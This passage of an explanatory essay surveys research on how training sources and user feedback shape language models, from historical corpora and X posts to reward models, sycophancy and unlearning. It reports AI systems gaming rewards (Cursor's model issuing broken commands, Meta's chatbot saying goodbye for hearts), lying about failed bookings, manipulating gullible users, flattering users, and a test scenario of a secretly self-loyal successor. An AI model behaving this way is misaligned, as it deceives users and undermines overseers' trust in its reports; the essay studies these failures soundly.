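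So some of a model's apparent ability on a test is familiarity with how the questions are written. People whose English resembles the corpus may get better answers for the same reason, though this experiment didn't test that.

A Chinese project made a cleaner comparison by changing only one source. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) trained small models on books written before 1840 and measured the ratio of their surprise at events after that date to their surprise at events up to 1820. Adding later court records to the corpus lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The two models' results began to differ in the 1820s, when the added records start.

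These results concern knowledge and style, and there is much less evidence on attitudes. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend people. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning about TypewriterLM, and add that later social values could have entered it unnoticed, because finding them would require eliciting particular answers and judging each one.

Old books also leave out some people's views. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that the characters talkie produces are mostly the well-off, literate people who got into print, such as physicians, journalists and gentlemen. Women and others whom publishers excluded are much harder to find. The tipping example has a similar gap on a smaller scale, but the people missing from old books had hardly any chance to write.

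Such gaps matter because some researchers want to use historical models to study what people once believed. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes projects in Zurich and Mannheim with this aim. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants predict talkie's answers to 12 moral questions taken from old opinion surveys. The researchers collected one answer per question from the model in advance, so a correct prediction matches the model's answer but not necessarily the view of anyone alive in 1930. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, also cautions that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them.

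Still, it seems hard to make up for the choice of pretraining text later. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of old prose didn't make it write in a period style. Further training on old texts produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively concluded that a convincing historical model may need to be trained on period text from the start.

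### Short, popular posts from X

People on X often write to catch attention, and their posts help to train Grok. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested how such posts affect a model's behavior. From a million public posts, they selected "junk" posts with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and control posts with more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. They continued the pretraining of four finished models on about 1.2 million tokens of either junk or control posts, roughly the length of ten novels, and then briefly retrained the models to follow instructions.

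The results for one of the models, Meta's Llama 3 8B, show why the control group matters:

| Test | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Going along with harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| "Psychopathy" in a personality test (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

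The junk posts did more damage than the control posts on every row, but the control posts, which were long and unpopular, also made the model worse. They raised its "psychopathy" score about half as much as the junk did. Some of the damage therefore comes from training a finished model on a narrow batch of posts, whatever their quality. The personality scores are also erratic. Narcissism fell after the control posts and rose after the junk.

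The junk and control posts also differed in both length and popularity. When the researchers separated these, popularity alone lowered the score on the science questions by 16.6 points, and length alone lowered it by 10.0. Length had the larger effect on how the model handled harmful requests. The most common failure was answering without working through the problem, a predictable result of training on very short texts.

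They also tried a definition based on content, using another model to pick out posts with clickbait language or conspiracy theories. These posts lowered the science score to 67.7, compared with 76.6 for better posts. Replacing a fifth of them with better posts brought the score back up. The two groups barely differed on harmful requests.

"Brain rot" is too strong a name for this. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a small amount of unusual text at the end of training can noticeably change how a model behaves. It provides little evidence about what happens when the same posts are a tiny fraction of trillions of tokens and appear early in training.

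### Stories about dangerous AI

Novelists have written about murderous computers for decades, and safety researchers publish detailed warnings about how AI systems might deceive people. Both groups wrote for human readers, but their work is now in the training data from which models learn how an AI assistant is likely to behave.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training text about AI makes models less aligned, meaning less inclined to act as their developers intend. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One got ordinary text. Another got ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

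The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can either follow the developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The artificial documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks, so that the researchers could see whether any effect would spread to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

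| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

This is stronger evidence about conduct than the X study, because the researchers controlled the text from the start of training. Removing people's existing writing about AI lowered the share of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. Adding good examples had a large effect that spread to new scenarios, and it worked even when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of pretraining. Adding bad examples had a small effect, which didn't spread to new scenarios.

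The models that got good examples scored an average of two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability. Training runs were expensive, so the researchers couldn't repeat them to measure chance variation. The models were also too small for realistic tasks, and a model that can choose the better of two written options can still behave badly when no options are listed.

Even so, the results are not a good reason for safety researchers to stop publishing warnings. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and the effective documents often described an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it.

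### When bad text helps

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of training data made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at recognizing it. Filtering for general quality also made models worse at recognizing toxic text and, surprisingly, made them produce more of it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, the filtered web corpus, plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from nothing to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic and scored the output from 0 to 100:

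| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity with no 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was, as expected, more toxic than the model trained without it, but it was less toxic under every treatment.

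The researchers' explanation depends on how a model stores concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length one. A value near 0 means the concept stands apart, and a value near 1 means it nearly coincides with another. In a toy model, a concept with few training examples was highly entangled, and adding examples separated it from the others.

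Steering shifts a model's internal values away from the toxic direction as the model writes. If that direction overlaps with how the model represents medical words for body parts, for example, the shift will also damage its use of those words. With more examples of abuse, the toxic direction overlaps less with harmless language.

The benefit peaked at around 10% and then declined, though the researchers warn that the right amount will differ for other models. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer who adds abusive text to the corpus relies on someone to apply the treatment afterwards, and anyone who downloads the untreated model gets the more toxic version.

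Harmless text can also have bad effects. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless preferences. Models trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses, and those trained on crude toilet-related preferences did so in 4.5%. An earlier study had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately harmful code. The rates come from different setups, but they suggest that a sudden change in the kind of text may explain some effects that researchers have blamed on its content. The same could be true of the control posts from X.

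### How much post-training removes

Almost nobody uses a model straight after pretraining, so these effects matter mainly if they survive post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) gives good evidence that post-training changes a great deal. It compares models with people who took part in psychology experiments. Before post-training, newer Qwen models resembled people more than older ones. Post-training made models less like people in every type of experiment, and this gap has widened in newer generations. A finished chatbot is therefore a poor guide to what the people in its corpus thought.

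Post-training can also bring in a new outlook. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides from before 1931 to teach talkie to converse, but had a modern Claude model rate its answers. After this training, an early version wrote in bullet-pointed lists. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by allowing only answers whose vocabulary came from the historical source passage, apart from small words such as "the".

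Other evidence shows that the effects of pretraining persist after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included good examples. Surprisingly, the model pretrained with added bad examples ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. As with the 4chan result, the reason may be that a model has to represent bad behavior clearly before post-training can suppress it.

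The effects of the X posts also lasted. Xing and colleagues retrained the damaged Llama model on 50,000 general instruction examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk posts. The model improved but remained 17 points below the original on the science questions. Developers of commercial chatbots use far more post-training, so additional training might close the gap.

Post-training sometimes reduces one bias and leaves another. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares how positively models write about different groups before and after instruction training. Before the training, all five models available in both versions wrote somewhat more negatively about Islam than about Christianity. Afterwards, this gap was smaller in every model and gone in one. But all five also wrote much more negatively about atheism, and that gap stayed the same or grew. In a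 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it went from −0.75 to −1.00.

One possible reason is that developers look for bias against Muslims but seldom for bias against atheists. Another is that sentiment-analysis software may count phrases like "denies the existence of God" as negative, even in a neutral description. Either way, developers can't assume post-training has removed an attitude nobody tested for.

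Further training may also hide a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that models trained further on cleaner text were less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but certain opening words could still elicit it. Li and colleagues cite later work suggesting that common post-training methods bypass whatever in the model produces toxic text but leave it intact, so further training can bring the toxic output back, sometimes by accident.

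All of these training experiments used models far smaller than today's leading chatbots, and most used simpler post-training. Companies could repeat them at full size, but they haven't published comparisons that would show how much of Reddit's influence, for example, remains in a finished product.

### The same text with a new purpose

The experiments support the claim that sources affect a model's opinions, though the shifts are often small and the tests crude. They also support an effect on behavior, at least in small models, but its size and even its direction depend on when the text is introduced and what training follows. None of the experiments varied the purpose while keeping the text the same, so they don't show whether a change of purpose does harm by itself.

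Suppose two developers train identical models on the same 10,000 letters, in the same order and with the same settings, but only one has the writers' permission to use the letters for AI. Every calculation comes out the same, so the two models end up with identical parameters, and any harm from the missing permission falls on the writers.

That harm can be real without showing up on any benchmark. When Lee Luda repeated people's names and addresses, the damage came from what the messages contained and who saw them. But suppose a model is trained on the email the woman sent her brother about her miscarriage and never reveals a word of it. She can still object that she wrote to her brother and a company used her message for something else without asking. Whether that is a serious wrong depends on her rights and reasonable expectations, so test scores can't settle it.

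The original purpose can still affect a model through the writing. People write differently for a brother, a newspaper's subscribers or a crowd of strangers on X. The short, popular posts in the X experiment are short partly because of what people use the platform for. A developer who reuses them also gets writing habits that suited the original audience but may not suit the new one.

However, writing text specifically for AI training doesn't guarantee a better result. Tice and colleagues had the artificial documents about badly behaved AI systems generated for training, so they involved no purpose drift, but they still made the untreated model slightly worse. The library supplied the Harvard books for a search index, yet historians may find the model trained on them useful, and almost all of its training text came from people who are long dead.

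## Votes, likes and ratings reused as training signals

Online services collect people's judgments as well as their writing. Readers upvote a comment, tap a heart or click a thumbs-up, usually to move something up the page, thank someone or report that an answer helped. OpenAI used such votes to choose text for WebText, keeping only links from Reddit with at least 3 karma. In post-training, developers use votes more directly, as judgments of what a good answer looks like.

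But a click doesn't record its reason, so an upvote for a correct answer counts the same as one for a joke.

### How votes become a score

To learn from votes, a developer usually trains a reward model, which scores another model's answers. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's character chatbots, use a standard formula that goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

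P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The reward model scores two answers, and the logistic function of the difference between the scores gives the probability that a person will prefer the first. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The developer trains the reward model on many pairs in which people preferred one answer, adjusting its parameters to make those preferences more probable. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

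Suppose a parenting forum in 2012 had a "helpful" button. A mother posts a reply about a teddy bear ten minutes after the question. A nurse posts fuller instructions the next morning, when most readers have left the thread.

| | Mother's reply | Nurse's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who see it | 600 | 100 |
| Share who click "helpful" | 5% | 12% |
| Votes | 30 | 12 |

A developer who compares the totals records the mother's reply as the winner, even though the nurse's readers were more than twice as likely to click. If the reward model had scored the nurse's reply at 1 and the mother's at 0, it predicted only a 27% chance that the mother's would win. The penalty for that prediction is −log 0.27, or about 1.3, compared with 0.3 if the nurse's reply had won. Training therefore lowers the nurse's score and raises the mother's.

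The reward model receives the text of the replies but not their posting times, so it can only use the text to predict which reply won. Quick replies are often short, so after thousands of similar pairs the model might learn to score short answers above complete ones.

Early votes also attract more votes. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. Those comments ended up with ratings about 25% higher on average.

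### Stanford's Reddit preferences

Stanford NLP's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities where people ask about subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score.

The documentation states this rule backwards in one place, and *Data Checklist* (2024) repeats the error. The rest of the documentation makes the intended rule clear, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which still uses the dataset, describes it correctly.

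The correction discards every early reply that deserved to win. It also doesn't remove the herding that Muchnik's team found, as Stanford NLP acknowledges. The researchers add that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more accurate one. *Data Checklist* found that comment length alone predicts some of the preferences, though far from all.

Reward models trained on the dataset pick the higher-voted response about 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They do poorly when the subject changes, for example from cooking to cars. This suggests that votes measure a particular community's preferences in addition to any general helpfulness. The communities also have very unequal influence, because the engineering forum supplied 62,888 pairs and the veterinary forum supplied 3,694.

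Others have since collected votes on a larger scale. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* has more than a million pairs and adds data from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. *WorldPM* (2025) uses data from Reddit, Stack Exchange and Quora, and treats the response with more net votes as the better one.

### Family quarrels as moral data

On Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" (AITA) forum, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) explains the four verdicts other users can give: the poster is at fault, the other side is, everyone is, or nobody is.

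*Scruples* (2020) turned the forum into a dataset for studying moral norms. It contains 32,766 stories, mostly from posts made between November 2018 and April 2019, and 626,714 individual judgments. The average story has 19 judgments, but the median is eight, so a few popular stories received many of the judgments. The dataset keeps the count for each verdict, which lets researchers train a model to predict disagreement instead of a single answer.

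Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, gave a single moral judgment on an action typed in by a user. For example, it rated helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. The researchers trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgments from several datasets. Many of the situations came from AITA, through Scruples and another collection, but paid workers had supplied most of the verdicts. Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that such a system turns a description of what some people think into a rule about what is right.

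Little is known about who posts and votes on AITA. Stanford NLP notes that demographic figures are available for Reddit as a whole, whose users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, but not for individual communities. AITA's users could easily be different. Posters often mention their age and gender, so researchers can estimate who they are, but people who upvote comments reveal nothing about themselves.

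The voters also hear only one side of a dispute. If a woman describes a fight with her sister over their mother's care, strangers judge the sister from an account she has never seen. Their votes may be good enough for an online argument, but they are a weak basis for teaching a model how to treat people in the sister's position.

### AITA as a test of flattery

Researchers have found a better use for the forum in testing whether chatbots tell people what they want to hear. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, which tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in personal advice. Earlier tests mostly looked for it in factual questions, where a model might accept a user's wrong answer.

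The researchers took 2,000 AITA posts whose top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 whose top comment didn't, and gave them to eight models. On average, the models cleared the poster in 42% of the posts where the top comment had blamed them. Individual models ranged from 18% to 65%. One poster had left bags of trash hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment said visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

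The team also compared the models with human advisers on 3,027 open-ended questions. GPT-4o labeled the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels. Models offered emotional validation in 76% of answers, compared with 22% for humans, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90% of cases, compared with 60% for humans. Some of that warmth may be welcome, but the researchers also found that datasets used in post-training reward the same behavior, so developers may be teaching it unintentionally.

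When a model disagrees with Reddit's AITA forum, it could be flattering the user or just be more lenient than the forum. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used a version of the test that depends less on the forum being right. They gave each model 1,000 quarrels, told once by each side, and counted how often it judged both sides not at fault. Because the models had to choose between "at fault" and "not at fault", a model that blamed neither side for reasons other than flattery would also appear sycophantic.

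One study tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each through its public website and through the API that programmers use. The models were generally more sycophantic on their websites. In the most extreme comparison, using the website multiplied the odds of a sycophantic answer by 7.56, which would raise a rate of 20% through the API to about 65% on the website. DeepSeek was an exception when judging quarrels, clearing both sides in 82.3% of them through the API and 43% on its website. Of 113 earlier studies of sycophancy covered by a recent review, 96% had mainly used APIs, so they may have underestimated the sycophancy that ordinary users see.

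### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favor agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of the clicks, so they may not have been the main cause of the flattery.

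OpenAI's checks failed partly because they relied on similar evidence. In a trial before the launch, a small number of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model. It has since promised to add such a test and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

Training on chatbot ratings is a smaller case of purpose drift than training on Reddit votes, since people who rate a chatbot's answer can expect the company to learn from it. But a rating takes on a different meaning when the company uses it as a reward. A man who clicks thumbs-up on a comforting answer after an argument with his boss is reporting that he feels better. Rewarding the model for his click trains it to comfort other people in similar situations, including those who were in the wrong.

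OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on side-by-side choices that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Early versions trained heavily on such signals did not improve much on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. The company didn't abandon the approach after the withdrawal. In a December 2025 memo relayed by Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "better use of user signals".

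### Learning which users to manipulate

An experiment from before the GPT-4o episode suggests that flattery is a mild outcome. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. They built four settings with about 128,000 different opening situations:

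| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user making that choice and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
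| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model had safety training and initially behaved well in almost all of these situations, but it learned the harmful behavior within a few rounds.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement and made the rest sensible. The descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in these users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished these users from the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they rarely include the cues that set off the behavior.

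The researchers designed the simulated users' behavior, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward bad advice. It does show that harm can occur even if few people do. Average satisfaction rises, so a company that looks only at that measure could miss the harm.

### What Meta and Cursor have reported

Meta has run similar training on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the predicted hearts a different weight in each, and tested every version on at least a million prompts:

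| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often tap a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version therefore started saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The 28% rise in hearts was small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra per 100,000 messages.

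In Meta's 2026 report on its character chatbots, Nie and colleagues concluded that reward models built on users' behavior were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a chatbot is trained to produce answers that score higher. Users tended not to click thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question, but to click it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was often flattering them. In the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, but users engaged less.

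Cursor, the coding tool, learns from what people do even when they don't rate anything. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Programmers who keep an edit want a working program and may not know that keeping it also helps train the model.

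Cursor's model exploited loopholes too. The company had left failed commands out of the training data, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written.

### Scale and correction

Developers usually train reward models on the judgments of paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers. The main argument for learning from users, made by Han and colleagues, is that these annotators may not care about what users care about. A cook with ten pounds of raspberries has a better reason to judge an answer about raspberries than an annotator does. Votes are also cheap, and they cover far more subjects and people than a company could hire annotators for. Hearts seem to be a meaningful signal too. New Meta AI users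 who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the following weeks, though this doesn't show that it gave them good advice.

Collecting more votes reduces random error but not bias. If ten times as many readers had visited the parenting forum, the mother would have won by 300 votes to 120, and the wrong conclusion would have looked more certain. A large group of voters may also be unrepresentative, since most users never tap the heart.

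Some corrections measurably help. Stanford NLP found that a reward model for the cooking forum became more accurate on close contests when it trained only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with at most five pairs per post. (*VPO* (2024) proposes using the vote counts, so that a narrow win counts for less than a wide one.) In Meta's heart experiment, the lower weight kept most of the helpfulness and avoided the repeated goodbyes.

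To train the character chatbots, Nie and colleagues kept the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward and used predictions of users' behavior only to help rank candidate answers for later training. They report that this prevented the overtraining seen in the twelfth version. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, but engagement is a poor measure of whether these conversations are good for users such as lonely teenagers.

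Cursor fixed the broken commands by counting them as failures, and changed its reward when monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits. Such fixes depend on someone noticing the problem. Programmers soon notice when code doesn't run, but flattery may go unreported because the people receiving it enjoy it.

Safety measures worked less well in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Adding standard safety examples barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this led the model to stop lying about successful bookings but start discouraging people from traveling, which is harder to detect.

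After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would suit advice better, because people often learn only later whether it was good. But Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether someone keeps using a chatbot, are much harder to predict from a single answer than a heart reaction is.

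## Objecting, deleting and unlearning

Suppose the man who blogged about his father's dementia is called Colm and lives in Cork. His father is still alive, and the blog gives his father's name and diagnosis and Colm's email address. Colm wants AI developers to leave the blog out of their models. How much they can do depends mostly on when he asks.

### Before anyone trains on the blog

If no developer has copied the blog yet, leaving it out takes almost no effort. Colm can take the pages down or put them behind a password, though he would lose the carers who read them. He could also use an opt-out list, which the EDPB suggests in its draft guidelines on scraping. The developer runs the list, and people register their pages or accounts on it before the crawler visits. Colm would have to find every developer that keeps such a list and tell each of them who he is. His entry also wouldn't cover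 a charity newsletter that had reprinted one of his posts.

Once a developer has a copy, someone has to find it among billions of pages. Searching by web address is easy, and the software that developers use to remove near-duplicates can find the reprint. These searches cost little compared with training, but Colm has to ask before training starts, and developers seldom announce when that will be.

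Colm has a stronger case than most people because information about his father's dementia is health data. Under the draft guidelines, a developer that collects such data by accident should delete it as soon as it notices, or when the person concerned plausibly points it out. Here that person is Colm's father, so Colm would have to act on his behalf.

### Why deleting the page doesn't change the model

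A corpus consists of separate records, so an engineer can delete one. A trained model has only parameters. At each training step t, the software changes the parameters θ according to

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where g(t) is the direction that would raise the penalty on that step's text fastest, and η is a small step size. Colm's page affects one of these steps and slightly shifts a huge number of parameters. Every later step then starts from the shifted parameters, so its own adjustment comes out slightly different too. Subtracting the original adjustment at the end would leave all the later effects in place. The EDPB accepts that, with current technology, developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model.

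This matters in practice mainly when the model has memorized the text. Most pages leave traces too faint for anyone to recover.

### How researchers measure memorization

A model has memorized a passage if training on it made the model give that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens from the training data, show the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly. They can also calculate the chance of an exact match by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each of the last 50 tokens. If each probability is 0.99, the model will produce all 50 about 61% of the time, but if each is 0.9, it will do so only about once in 200 tries.

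A model can sometimes complete a passage it hasn't memorized because the text is easy to guess. To account for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compare each passage with similar text that can't have been in the model's training data, such as Wikipedia entries written after that data ended (*Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, 2026). They tested whether OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, could produce the next ten tokens of Wikipedia entries. It did so correctly for 7.5% of the entries it had trained on and about 1.8% of those it hadn't, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was guesswork.

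The same comparison works for a single passage. If a researcher tests 999 unseen passages and four of them score at least as high as Colm's post, the chance of an unseen passage scoring that high is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.5%. That would be good evidence that the model memorized the post. A low score wouldn't show that the model hadn't memorized it, because the model may hold the text in a form that the test doesn't detect.

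### Email addresses and whole books

The evidence on whether models memorize personal details is mixed. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested models with up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Most of the email addresses and phone numbers that the models "leaked" depended on clues in the question. A model given someone's name and employer, for example, can often work out their email address. On questions with few such clues, the models recovered almost nothing.

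Some models clearly do memorize addresses, though. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, an experiment on the older model GPT-J produced an average of 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron emails it was trained on. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested newer and much larger models on 200 Enron addresses, leaving out any that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name. They then trained the models on 1,052 factual questions that had nothing to do with email, and tested them again:

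| Model | Parameters | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 31 | 74 |

The extra training data contained no addresses, so the training must have made addresses the models had already memorized easier to retrieve. Qwen3-8B recalled none of 100 invented addresses, which suggests that it wasn't just guessing more. DeepSeek refused to answer exactly as often as before the extra training, so a developer that checked only refusals would have missed the change.

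These figures come from the version of each model that recalled the most, which makes the increase look somewhat larger. The Enron emails have also been online in many copies for over 20 years, so Colm's address, which appears on one small blog, is probably safer. That isn't certain, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether a fine-tuned model memorized it.

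At the other extreme, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models released in 2025 and recovered almost all of a few famous books from one of them, though most of their tests recovered no more than a tenth of a book.

### Retraining, reversing and filtering

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. In the position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for a strict standard, under which the new model should be nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. A model that has merely learned to say "I don't know" about Colm's father doesn't meet this standard.

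Retraining on partitioned data can meet it. In a method called SISA, developers split the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. If Colm's page is in part 7, they retrain only the model for that part, starting from a copy saved before it was trained on the page. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious disadvantage for a language model. The savings in computation also shrink quickly as requests accumulate, because ten random requests would affect about eight of the 20 parts.

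*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that keeps a single model but logs the order of the data, the random choices and the step sizes during training. To delete a record, the software returns to a copy of the model saved before that record first appeared and repeats the training from there, giving the record zero weight. In a test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, every number matched those from a separate run without the record. The developer must have kept the log from the start, and many scattered deletion requests can mean repeating nearly the whole run.

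Gradient-based methods are much cheaper and work on ordinary models. They reverse pretraining for the text they want to remove, raising the penalty instead of lowering it. They minimize

−L(F) + λ · L(R)

where L(F) is the model's penalty on the text to forget, L(R) is its penalty on the text to keep, and λ sets how strongly to protect the latter. Pushing too hard damages the rest of the model. A widely used variant, negative preference optimization, treats the unwanted text as a bad answer and limits how far the model moves away from it.

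Researchers often test unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Its designers compare the altered model with one that was never trained on the deleted authors. Yoon and colleagues criticize several later papers for skipping this comparison and checking only that the model no longer gives the right answer, a test that a model can pass by refusing to answer.

Output filters are the simplest method. The company checks each draft answer for Colm's address or his father's name and blocks any answer that contains either. It can usually start doing this within hours of a request. Testers try to get around the filter by rewording or translating the question. Filters can also block too much. In late 2024, ChatGPT refused to write "David Mayer", a name many people share, and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

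A post on Privacy World, a law firm's blog, argues that such filters don't reduce the intrusion on people's rights because the data stays in the model. It contrasts the filters with search engines, which can remove a result for one person and verify that it has gone. The criticism goes slightly too far, because the family is better off if no stranger ever sees the diagnosis, even though the company hasn't deleted anything.

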